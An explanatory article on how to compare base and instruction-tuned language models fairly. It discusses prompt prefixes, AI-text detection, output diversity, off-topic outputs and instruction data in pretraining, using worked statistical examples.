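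An average covers more ground, but only relative to a particular set of prefixes. If $M(p)$ is the result with prefix $p$, the average is

$$\bar{M} = \sum_p w_p\, M(p),$$

where the weights $w_p$ add up to 1. Equal weights are a convenient choice, though users don't write all prompts equally often. Adding a conservative asker to the set would have moved the average for every model that Törnberg and Schimmel tested. An average also hides the spread: invented scores of −0.3, 0.5, −0.2 and 0 average to zero, yet only one of the four prefixes gave a neutral result.

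An auditor comparing a base model with its tuned version should calculate the difference in their scores for each prefix, then report the average and range of those differences. If the tuned model is further left with every prefix, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the choice of prefix, even if its size does. This is why Faulborn and colleagues' finding about tuning is more convincing than their finding that base models are neutral. If all the prefixes are instructions, though, the comparison also needs some opening cues that suit the base model.

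Averages are less useful for safety, where a rare failure can matter more than typical behaviour. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time with each of nine prefixes and 40% of the time with a tenth, the average is 4.9%, and an auditor who reports only that figure hides the prefix that most needs attention. The highest rate found shows that a serious failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it, which depends on how common such prompts are. An untested prompt could also produce a higher rate, and Röttger and colleagues point out that no finite set of tests can guarantee how a model will behave.

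The worst result is also partly luck. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 5% with every prefix, and an auditor samples 20 answers for each of ten prefixes. The chance that a given prefix produces at least three harmful answers, a measured rate of 15% or more, is about 7.5%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.075)^{10} \approx 0.54.$$

The auditor would therefore, more often than not, find a "worst prefix" whose measured rate is triple the true rate. Testing that prefix again on fresh samples removes this error. The search also has to be equally thorough for both models, because a base model tested with 100 prefixes will usually have a higher worst result than a tuned model tested with ten, even if the two are equally safe.

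## Do differences in style and diversity depend on the prompt?

A prompt can set the style of a text as well as its subject. Almost any model writes formal prose when asked for an academic essay, so a study of style needs prompts that keep base and instruction-tuned models on the same subject without specifying a style.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) built such prompts from 500 human-written texts, 100 in each of five domains. The base model got the first 75 to 100 tokens of the text, usually after a line naming the kind of document. The tuned model got a request in its chat template, with a topic and the first 50 tokens of the same text as a required opening:

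| Domain | Base model's prompt | Tuned model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| College essays | "The following is an academic essay." + text | Write an academic essay about this topic + opening |
| News articles | Text alone | Write a news article about this summary + opening |
| Scientific abstracts | "Abstract:" + text | Write an abstract for a paper with this title + opening |
| Short stories | "The following is a short story." + text | Write a short story based on this idea + opening |
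| Opinion pieces | "The following is an opinion piece." + text | Write an opinion piece about this topic + opening |

Anand and colleagues avoided giving base and tuned models identical prompts. Base models tend to degrade or copy boilerplate when given chat-style instructions, while tuned models tend to start with phrases such as "Sure! Here is" when given raw text. Either problem would distort the comparison. The researchers removed the opening from every output and kept only outputs within 20% of the length of the human continuation.

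They then ran the outputs through several AI-text detectors. Pangram, the most accurate in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't flag tuned text more often than base text, and it also flagged too much human writing.

A separate measure doesn't need a detector. For each word $i$ in a text of $N$ words, a program finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a large collection of mostly human text from before 2023. If $\ell_i$ is the length of that run, the overlap is

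$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i.$$

In news articles, the average was 11.7 words for human continuations, 7.8 for base models and 5.3 for tuned models. The order was the same in all five domains, but in opinion pieces the base and tuned models were much closer, at 5.1 and 4.8.

The prompts may explain part of this difference in overlap. The base models were given up to twice as much of the original text, so they were more likely to reproduce the rest from their training data. This would matter least for opinion pieces, the domain whose source texts the collection covers least.

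### What the topic and the opening add

Naming the genre in the prompt probably doesn't distort the comparison much. For essays, stories and opinion pieces, both prompts name the same genre, so they push both models toward formality to a similar degree. For news, only the tuned model's prompt names the genre, but the base model can recognize a news article from its first lines.

The topic gives the tuned model information that the base model lacks. For news, it is a journalist's summary of the whole article, with facts that the base model has to invent. A tuned model may cover those facts in order, which would make its text more regular. It is also asked for a complete essay or article, so it may add a conclusion, whereas the base model can carry on from the middle.

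The required opening should make the tuned model's text more like human writing, because it gives the model some human prose to match. But the base model gets 25 to 50 more tokens of that prose. Prefilling the tuned model's answer with the full text that the base model receives would remove this difference.

Anand and colleagues ran a control that gave three pairs of base and tuned models the same raw text. The tuned models still had higher detection rates, by 89.9 points for Gemma 2 9B, 50.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. With the paired prompts, the average gap in Pangram's detection rates was about 89 points. If the control also used Pangram, and these three base models are close to the average, the prompts account for almost none of Gemma's gap, over two fifths of Llama's and about two thirds of Qwen's.

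These shares are rough. Raw text also made the tuned models write substantially worse, and clumsy text may look less like AI writing. The control is still the study's best evidence about the prompt, and it shows large differences between models that a single average hides.

Another experiment changed the tuned model's activations instead of its prompt. The researchers calculated the average difference between the tuned and base models' activations, then removed that component while the tuned model wrote. This lowered Pangram's detection rate by at least 73 points in seven of 11 models, but by only about 6 points in OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B. Random changes of the same kind, tested on four models, lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points.

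This shows that much of the detectable style can disappear while the prompt stays the same. It doesn't show that the style comes from training alone. The activations came from a tuned model with a chat template and a base model without one, so the component may partly represent the tuned model's response to the template, like the pattern behind the disclaimers in Maczan's study.

### The same first sentence for both

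Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, had base and tuned models continue the same prefixes, which were the first sentences of 256 human-written and 256 AI-written passages, and scored only the new text. With human-written prefixes, GPTZero gave the base Llama 3 8B's text an average 96.7% probability of being human-written, compared with 30.3% for the tuned version. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen3 8B and for AI-written prefixes, which lowered the scores only slightly.

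The prompt here has no topic label or required opening that could favour one model. But a single complete sentence doesn't make it clear that a tuned model should continue the text, so it may comment on the sentence instead, and a comment in an assistant's voice is easy to detect. The base model may change the subject, but the detector doesn't check relevance, so a forum post about something else can still score as human.

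Xu and colleagues also kept the prefixes fixed and trained the tuned models further on ordinary educational web text, using plain next-token prediction. The continuations then regained much of their human-likeness, which the prompt can't explain because it hadn't changed.

Anand and colleagues' prompts may make the tuned model more formal, and Xu and colleagues' prefixes may make it reply to the text rather than continue it. Base models' text looks more human in both studies despite these different weaknesses, so neither weakness is likely to explain the direction of the result. Together with the results from further training, this is good evidence that post-training moves a model's writing toward a style that detectors recognize.

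The size of the effect is much less certain. When the base and tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model received the same text, the gap between them was about 51 points in one study and 82 in the other (using Pangram). The studies used different Llama releases, and one counted flagged texts while the other averaged probabilities. A longer human passage may also keep a tuned model closer to human style than a single sentence does.

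Both studies also use the same two commercial detectors, so their matching results show more about what these detectors recognize than about what readers would think. A detector trained mostly on assistants' writing could label a base model's text human because the text is unlike its training data. When Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare texts for fluency, the tuned models won 94% of the time against base models, with ties counted as half a win.

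### Hiding places and poems

Style is a feature of a single text, while diversity is how much outputs for the same prompt differ from one another. We have already seen tuned models write nearly identical "We are" sentences. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* compared base Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions on tasks where predictability is a disadvantage. The tuned versions received the task instructions in their chat templates, while the base model received them as plain text, sometimes reworded.

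In one task, the model repeatedly chose one of seven hiding places. Its opponent could see the model's probabilities and always searched the likeliest place. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, and a perfectly random player would score 71.4:

| Model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning only | −18.2 | 6.2 |
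| Tulu, with preference training | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full post-training | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The gap between the base model and any tuned version could come partly from the prompt. But the three Tulu versions share a chat template, and the score fell after preference training by 32 points in the smaller model and 36 in the larger one, so training very likely caused that drop.

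The researchers also asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and the tuned models strongly favoured 7. Raising the temperature until their next-token distributions were at least as uncertain as the base model's didn't spread their numbers as evenly as the base model's. The researchers think the higher temperature mostly made invalid answers more likely.

In a test of creativity, people compared four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones by the 70-billion-parameter models. They judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant, and they preferred it overall on only one topic. Three of the five coffee poems by Meta's tuned version began with the line "Rich aroma fills the air", and all five of its sleep poems began with "Softly". No two of the base model's poems on either topic shared a first line.

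This part of the study has no run in which the models received matching prompts. A plain request for a poem might lead a base model to imitate an obscure literary magazine, while a chat template encourages a pleasant reply. With only five poems per model and topic, the contests are also weak evidence of how original each model's poems typically are.

### How a fixed opening reduces diversity

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) used eight prompts that left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 completions of each from a base and a tuned model. For all eight prompts, the tuned model's most common topic came up more often than the base model's did, and the tuned model produced fewer topics overall.

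They also gave the tuned Llama 3.1 70B the same responses in different positions. It was most certain of each next token when the response was in the assistant's turn, and less certain when the response was in the user's turn or the template was removed. Format had only a modest effect on the base model. Some of a tuned model's narrowness therefore depends on where the text is placed.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the chat template by giving five tuned models the same instructions with and without it. The output was more diverse without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For example, when Llama 3 8B completed short stories from one test set, the average distance between its stories was 0.20 with the template and 0.38 without it. When asked for random news, a model wrote mostly about science with the template, but also covered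 sport, health and politics without it. Replacing the template's special tokens with plain labels for the user and assistant recovered only part of the diversity.

A fixed opening can have a similar effect, for a simple mathematical reason. Let $C$ be the opening of a response and $Y$ the rest of it. The total entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, is

$$H(C, Y) = H(C) + H(Y \mid C).$$

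Fixing the opening removes $H(C)$. Suppose a model has eight equally likely openings and four equally likely continuations of each. It can write 32 different responses, so the entropy is 5 bits. If the experimenter always supplies the same opening, only four responses are possible and the entropy falls to 2 bits, although the model hasn't changed.

An instruction prefix such as "Complete the sentence:" may reduce diversity by making the completions more conventional, even though it doesn't specify any words of the response.

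Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next tokens a model has on average. Their branching factor is the exponential of the entropy per token,

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a response of $N$ tokens, measured with natural logarithms. Tuned models' values were typically two to five times lower than base models', and at the start of a response the drop could be from 12 to 1.2. The tuned models had their chat templates, so this gap includes the effect of the format.

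Yang and colleagues then gave base models a short opening in an assistant's style, and the branching factor dropped rapidly. They suggest that tuning mainly steers a model toward narrow paths already present in the base model. This complicates studies of diversity because an opening alone can make a base model look more like a tuned one. An unexpected opening can have the opposite effect, since they also found that surprising text can raise the branching factor again.

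G. and Lindsey found that after a prefill such as "Haggis is", the base model was more certain of its next words if the prompt had asked for any food than if it had asked about haggis. They suggest that the prefill narrows an otherwise open response. That is plausible, but both conditions included the prefill, so we can't tell from this comparison how much difference the prefill made.

In many comparisons, the base model gets a light cue while the tuned model gets a template and an instruction. The prompt then narrows mainly the tuned model's outputs, and the study may attribute all of that narrowing to training.

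### When drift counts as diversity

Topic drift can create the same false result by inflating the base model's measured diversity. A common measure of diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of outputs. If some of a base model's outputs are off topic, their embeddings are far from the others and raise the average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two on-topic outputs are 0.3 apart on average, and that any pair with at least one off-topic output is 0.9 apart. If a share $d$ of the outputs drifts, the measured diversity is

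$$D = 0.3\,(1-d)^2 + 0.9\,\bigl[1-(1-d)^2\bigr].$$

With no drift, the score is 0.30. If 20% of the outputs drift, 36% of the pairs include at least one drifted output, and the score rises to 0.52. Even 5% drift raises it to 0.36.

Now suppose the tuned model's on-topic outputs would be as varied as the base model's if both had the same prompt, but the tuned model's fixed instruction lowers the average distance between them to 0.20. The base model then seems more than two and a half times as diverse, although training hasn't changed the variety of on-topic text.

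Counting topics has the same problem. If a tuned model names five foods in 50 answers, and a base model names the same five in 40 answers but switches to a different subject in each of the other ten, a count that includes the off-topic answers would give the base model 15 topics. The template-free prompts in Yun and colleagues' study could have a similar effect, because a tuned model without its template may also go off task.

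*Narrowing the Horizon* measures distances between relevant keywords instead of whole texts, because irrelevant output from base models would falsely inflate their diversity. The study covered eight model families, with 64 wordings of a question about climate solutions and 50 answers to each. Base models had the most varied keywords. On a second subject, poverty and homelessness, the average distance was 0.71 for base models and 0.59 for large tuned ones.

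The keyword filter helps, but it isn't perfect. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracted the keywords, and the researchers checked 195 of its results by hand. It found 94% of the keywords they had marked, and its F1 score was 0.84. These figures imply that about a quarter of the extracted keywords matched nothing the researchers had marked. Many of these may still have been relevant, but if base models produced more of the irrelevant ones, some of their extra diversity is noise.

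A relevance filter also can't remove drift that stays on the subject. If a base model answers the question and then starts another exercise about climate policy, the keywords from both count. The output limit was 100 tokens, so a base model that kept writing could include more ideas than a tuned model that stopped after the one sentence requested.

The paper describes the prompts as identical, but its appendix gives the two different templates quoted earlier. The person imagined in the base version may be more likely to bring up social justice, which appears in one of the paper's examples of base output. Both templates call for a description of a "concrete" solution, so that word can't explain the tuned models' preference for technology.

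The changes in topic were large. Tuned models mentioned renewable energy much more often than base models did, and alternative economic systems and social or political change less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large tuned models as for small base models. The paper reports this as 45 times more likely, but the difference in probability can be much smaller. If 10% of base outputs mentioned the topic, the odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 45 gives 5 to 1, or about 83% of outputs, which is about eight times as many. The comparison also combines tuning with an increase in model size.

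More room for ideas might explain why rare topics appear more often in the base models' outputs, but not why renewable energy appears so much more often in the tuned models' outputs. The evidence for a real shift in topics is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact difference in diversity. To isolate the prompt's effect, the tuned models could also complete the sentence given to the base models.

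The study does show that prompts affect diversity within a single model. Four commercial tuned models gave more varied answers to the usual question when they first had to list 15 ideas that were as distinct as possible. Alternative economic systems remained rare in their answers, however.

### What appears when the prompt is almost empty

The direction of drift also differs between model families. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 outputs from 16 models, using prompts that named no topic and no chat template. Together AI's summary of that work, *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think about?* (2026), gives "Actually," and a single full stop as examples of these prompts.

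Model families differed in what they wrote, and these differences persisted across prompts, although one prompt, "Let's think step by step," may itself suggest mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models wrote about literature most often, in 9.1% of outputs. DeepSeek models often wrote religious text, and Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice questions. Since these figures group models by family, they don't measure the effect of tuning.

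With a weak prompt, a Qwen model that drifts off topic may start an exam, while a Llama model may start a story. Even if both drifted equally often, the exams and stories would affect a measure of style differently. A detector might also score them differently, so its results would partly reflect the change in genre.

The effect on diversity is harder to predict. If all of a model's off-topic outputs are exam questions, they will resemble one another. If they were 0.5 apart in the earlier example instead of 0.9, the score with 20% drift would fall only from 0.52 to 0.50, because only 4% of pairs consist of two off-topic outputs. With more drift, such pairs are more common, so their similarity lowers the score more.

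Many outputs also became repetitive. GPT-OSS models tended to repeat the marks that open and close a code block, while Llama models sometimes repeated links to personal social media accounts. Two outputs full of the same marks are nearly identical, so repetition can lower a model's diversity score, while changes of subject can raise it. A base model with both problems could have a typical score even if few of its outputs continued the text.

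## When does a base model's output count as an answer?

Given a multiple-choice question, a base model may continue with "C" and then explain why C is a common mistake. A program that reads only the first letter marks the answer wrong, although the model may have been continuing a textbook page that discusses the wrong options first. Chan and colleagues use this example to argue against testing base models for reasoning.

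Chan and colleagues start from the principle that a test should measure what a model's training rewarded. Suppose researchers test how well image classifiers trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones can guess a patient's gender. If the classifiers do worse on older patients, this doesn't show that classifiers trained to recognise gender would have the same bias. Similarly, pretraining rewards a base model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is correct. Better training text doesn't solve this, because good textbooks include mistakes on purpose. Chan and colleagues found such a mistake in OLMo 2's pretraining data, an example of a common error in applying supply and demand.

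They conclude that a base model's wrong answer may not be a failed attempt at a right one, and that findings about its errors or inner workings may not hold for its tuned version. Both conclusions affect a lot of research. All 23 representative studies they list tested base models, and 12 tested only base models.

### Ann's lunch and Sam's dinner

One case study starts with two mechanisms that other researchers have found in language models. The first picks out the names in a text and favours the one that hasn't been repeated. The second finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Suppose the prompt is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". A model with only these two mechanisms would write "Sam" and then copy "made dinner", which is a valid conclusion.

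Neither mechanism involves logic. If the second sentence were "Sam made dinner," the same model would output the conclusion that Ann had lunch, which is a fallacy because Sam might have made dinner anyway.

To see whether real models behave like this, Chan and colleagues combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of actions to make 7,600 valid prompts and 7,600 matching invalid ones. They tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. They counted an output only if it began with the exact sentence that the two mechanisms would produce. Most models wrote that sentence for most prompts of both kinds. Gemma 3 1B wrote it much less often for the invalid prompts, but exceptions like this tended to come from getting the tense wrong or mixing up the actions, as in "Ann had dinner", rather than from better logic.

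The experiment shows that most of these models write a fallacy about as readily as a valid conclusion. It doesn't show that they rely on the two mechanisms, since other processes could produce the same sentences. It included no tuned models, so it can't show whether tuning helps. The prompt also favours the fallacy, because a writer who has just written "Therefore," rarely goes on to say that nothing follows. Putting the same sentences in a textbook chapter on fallacies would be a better test of whether the models can distinguish the two forms.

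### Can a prompt make the correct answer likely?

It seems too strong to call a base model's correct answers "purely incidental" to its training, as Chan and colleagues do. A good prompt makes the correct answer the most plausible text. If a document looks like a careful solution, predicting its next line well requires getting the maths right. The tumour analogy is weak here because nothing in the classifiers' training rewarded them for recognising gender, whereas pretraining text contains many correctly solved problems, and a model that can work out the answers predicts that text better.

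Earlier examples support the reply. A two-token opening nearly doubled Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500, and Liu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 0.0% to 69.0% by dropping the DeepSeek-R1 template. But these results also support Chan and colleagues' warning, because a researcher who saw only the 0.0% might have concluded that the model couldn't do maths.

Chan and colleagues accept part of the reply. They use the term "instruction-following confound" for the doubt about whether an output is an attempt at the task. They agree that steering a base model toward following instructions can control for this confound, but they think the researcher has to show that the control works. They trust solved examples less, because a model may copy the examples' format or their mix of answers. They also accept base models' benchmark scores as a convenient way to track progress during development.

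A high score on problems that are hard to guess is therefore good evidence of ability, unless the model has memorised the answers, while a low score is evidence only about that model with that prompt. Chan and colleagues' argument is strong against claims that base models can't do something, but much weaker against claims that they can. The reply doesn't help with opinions and style, because there is no correct answer for a prompt to draw out.

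Tuned models can have the same problem. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that base models beat their tuned versions on the school-maths benchmark GSM8K when the prompt contained no solved examples. The largest drop with tuning was 32.67%, for Llama 3 70B. The tuned models matched or beat the base models only when given examples. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models depend on particular prompt patterns instead of reasoning. But the examples may also have led the tuned models to write answers in the form the scoring program expected.

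The evidence on whether findings carry over between base and tuned models is mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested base and tuned Qwen3 models on two grammar tasks in which the right word depends on what comes later. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", but the tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" before a number they had to work out. The base models gave the correct number even after the wrong verb, so their grammatical errors didn't come from failing to calculate it.

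### Completion traps

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* has clear examples of outputs that are not attempts to answer. One prompt describes Clara, the overworked student mentioned earlier, and asks for a creative solution to her problem. Besides the Gemma output about partial credit, the paper quotes the base Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?", and the base Qwen3-8B, which wrote "In order to entice donors, you would like to take the following approach:".

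All three extend the task description. The paper calls these cases "completion traps", in which the base model either adds a short fragment to the prompt or stops at once because the text already looks complete. The empty responses after a closing code fence are of the second kind. Removing the fences was reasonable in a study of how models write code, but it means the results come from a prompt that the researchers had repaired for the base models.

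Such failures can reverse a result. The study's main measure is the total entropy of a response,

$$\mathrm{CE}^{*} = H(N, Y_{1:N} \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $N$ the length of the response and $Y_{1:N}$ its tokens. A short fragment has few tokens over which to build up entropy, so completion traps lower the base model's total. These are the values for stories by Gemma 3 12B:

| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Change with tuning |
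|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 692 | 892 | +29% |
| Five examples | 995 | 537 | −46% |

Tuning appears to make the stories more varied in total without examples, but less varied with five examples. The examples also changed the length of the outputs. Base models' outputs got longer because the models often went on to write more questions and answers, while tuned models wrote shorter stories because the example answers were short. Entropy per token fell with tuning under both prompts, so that finding is safer than any claim about the total.

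### Discard or count?

Once some outputs have gone off topic, researchers can discard them or count them as outputs without the trait they are studying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base and a tuned model each produce 100 outputs:

| | On topic | On topic with the trait | Rate if off-topic outputs are discarded | Rate if they are counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 | 30 | 50% | 30% |
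| Tuned | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

Discarding puts the base model ahead by 10 points, and counting puts it behind by 10. The two rates are related by

$$P(\text{trait and on topic}) = P(\text{on topic}) \times P(\text{trait} \mid \text{on topic}),$$

which for the base model is 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.5. Counting measures how often this prompt produces an on-topic output with the trait. Discarding measures how common the trait is among the outputs that stay on topic. Neither shows what the 40 missing outputs would have contained if the model had stayed on topic. Anything from none to all of them might have had the trait, so the base model's rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%.

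Discarding off-topic outputs can also create a difference between models that behave identically when on topic. Suppose 50 prompts are about jobs and 50 are about politics, and that in both models the trait appears in 60% of on-topic outputs about jobs and 20% of those about politics. The tuned model always stays on topic, so its rate is 40%. The base model stays on topic for 45 of the job prompts but only 15 of the political ones. Its rate is (27 + 3) / 60, or 50%, which is higher only because 45 of the 60 remaining outputs are about jobs.

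Comparing the models separately for each kind of prompt removes this error, as does sampling until every prompt has the same number of on-topic outputs. Neither method helps if, among outputs for the same prompt, those with the trait are more likely to stay on topic than those without it.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that a model answered ambiguous questions more often after training on response style, and that this accounted for almost all of the change in the bias a user would encounter. The paper draws no conclusion about the model's underlying preferences, because the training also changed which questions the model answered.

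Published studies handle failed outputs in different ways. *BAIT* (2026) tests whether models can find passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, and it scores an unusable output as having found none. About 10% of GPT-5.6's outputs were unusable without examples and 13% with ten examples, which lowered the share of passages the model was credited with finding. This scoring is fair for measuring how useful the model is as it stands, but it understates how well the model recognises biases.

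*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses a model judge to discard corrupted text, such as streams of unrelated fragments, but keeps refusals, factual errors and unsafe content. The study then calculates its rate of emergent misalignment only from responses that score above 50 for coherence. Shapira and colleagues' filter on answer tokens went further and removed whole pairs of models from a game.

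Excluding responses rarely affects all models equally. In *MAEBE* (2025), a study of groups of models that discuss questions together, a judge classed 23.9% of the Llama model's responses as off topic or as comments on the discussion. Of the Google model's responses, 24.9% were empty or irrelevant. The other models had very few responses excluded.

The reasons for excluding outputs can also differ between base and tuned models. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to rate descriptions of people using only a number, for example to say how likely they would be to hire someone. Base models gave many more invalid responses than tuned models, often by writing free text or listing several options. A few of the tuned models' invalid responses were refusals to make a hiring decision. Among the human participants, at most 0.8% of responses were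 invalid.

A list of several options may contain no judgment, but a refusal is probably behaviour the model learned in tuning. Discarding both kinds of output removes noise from the base model's results, but it also removes real behaviour from the tuned model's. A study that compares the two models should therefore report refusals separately, give the number of off-topic outputs, and show the results both with these outputs discarded and with them counted. If the two methods give opposite results, we can't tell from the data which model shows more of the trait.

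### How to measure whether an output is on topic

An on-topic continuation has to stay on the subject and continue the text. A measure that checks only the subject favours tuned models, since the invented reply "Liking yellow doesn't tell us much about a person's job" is on the subject but doesn't complete the sentence. "She likes blue" follows naturally in a worksheet, so a measure that checks only whether the output follows naturally favours base models.

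Human raters can apply both criteria, although they may judge a tuned model more leniently because its prose is polished. Hiding the models' names helps only partly, since an assistant's style is easy to recognise. The larger obstacle is the cost of rating many responses by hand. Weeber and colleagues collected more than a million responses from each model, so they used a program to decide which were valid. It looked for numbers on the rating scale. This method is quick and consistent, but it can't distinguish a rating from any other number that falls on the scale.

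Embedding similarity also takes little compute. A program measures how close each output is to the prompt and rejects those below a threshold. Outputs that repeat the prompt's words score higher, such as a tuned model's restated request or a base model's loop. The program also compresses a long text into a vector the same size as a short text's, so a change of subject in the last paragraph may barely affect the score.

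Such a filter would be circular for semantic leakage. "School bus driver" is probably closer to a prompt about yellow than "accountant" is, though both complete the sentence. A strict threshold would keep the first and reject the second, which would raise the Leak-Rate instead of making it more accurate.

Model judges can apply written criteria to many responses. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort responses to 500 maths questions into answers and sentence completions, regardless of quality. This is a good design because it separates attempting a question from getting it right. But most judges are tuned models, and they may accept an assistant's comment as normal while rejecting a blunt or odd continuation as incoherent.

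The remedy is to check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand for each model type, because high overall accuracy can hide errors that fall mostly on base models. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one in five of the base model's on-topic outputs in the earlier example, regardless of whether they have the trait. Counting the rejected outputs in the total lowers the measured rate from 30% to 24%. Discarding them leaves the rate at 50%, because 24 of the remaining 48 outputs have the trait. Discarding is less sensitive to this kind of error, but only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the trait, which might not be true in a study of slang, for instance.

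### Base models trained on instructions

Many recent base models have been trained on instructions with answers, not only on ordinary documents as we have assumed so far. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its training data in unusual detail. The last 100 billion tokens of the model's main training mix, used in mid-training, included 5.0% from Flan, a collection of instruction data, and 1.1% from the data used to instruction-tune an earlier model, Tulu 3. About another 8% was reasoning traces, whose effect on openings such as "Okay" we discussed earlier. The developers included these data partly to prepare the model for post-training.

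An intermediate version of Olmo 3, trained on the same number of tokens but without instructions or reasoning traces, averaged 48.8 on the developers' base-model benchmarks, compared with 50.7 for the full mix. In maths, the scores were 43.1 and 48.7. The base model therefore already has some of the improvement that another developer might get from instruction tuning, so the gap between base and tuned Olmo 3 does not include it.

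The format of the instruction data also matters. When the developers trained on Tulu 3 data with special chat tokens, the base model began to produce those tokens in its answers and scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.43 without the tokens and 46.02 with the chat markers written as ordinary text. The developers attribute the drop mainly to the scoring program, which could no longer extract the answers and so counted them as wrong.

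For the final model, they separated messages with a blank line instead, so in that part of the training text a blank line marks where a user's request ends and the reply begins. This may be one more reason why Olmo-3-7B did so much better on maths after a blank line than after a single newline, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

Chat data influenced Olmo 3 even earlier, when its developers chose web pages for training. They trained a classifier to score pages for quality, and its examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They used the scores to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat. A base model can therefore learn from text that resembles an assistant's replies even if nobody adds chat transcripts to its training data.

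Olmo 3 is not the only base model trained on instruction data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17.0 billion tokens of Flan in the mid-training collection for OLMo 2. Qwen2's developers added instruction data to its pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. Such training may explain why Qwen2.5 base models needed no template to answer questions in Liu and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate in those tests, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure base model". The low rate is only indirect evidence of that, since a model might have seen instructions in a format unlike the bare question.

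LLaMA 1's refusals suggested that a model can behave like an assistant without being trained on chat transcripts. Pythia 12B, whose training text also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only speaker labels, and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant.

Chan and colleagues concede that the boundary between base and tuned models is blurred, but argue that pretraining data still includes faulty reasoning, whereas developers select post-training data for correct responses and mark them with a chat template. This is a reasonable argument for treating a tuned model's output as an attempt to answer. But the base model is still not a clean baseline, because comparing it with the tuned model measures only the effect of instruction data added after pretraining.

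Most models released as "base" contain some instruction data, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, but a few developers offer cleaner baselines. To provide one, Arcee published TrueBase, a version of its 400-billion-parameter model saved after 10 trillion tokens and before any instruction data. It also released the base model trained on the full 17 trillion tokens and a lightly post-trained chat version. Comparing only TrueBase and the chat version would mix the effects of post-training with those of 7 trillion more tokens of pretraining, so the comparison needs to include the full base model.

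TrueBase was probably trained on some text written by other models. Arcee AI reports that the full data set includes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Only the last 7 trillion tokens of training came after TrueBase was saved, so if each synthetic token was used once, at least 1 trillion of them came before.

Older models avoid this problem, but they are less like the tuned models of interest. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last model in its tests not trained on text from earlier language models. Davinci-002 came close to human style on a dimension where most other models did not. Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall, so training on model-written text doesn't necessarily make a base model's prose less human.
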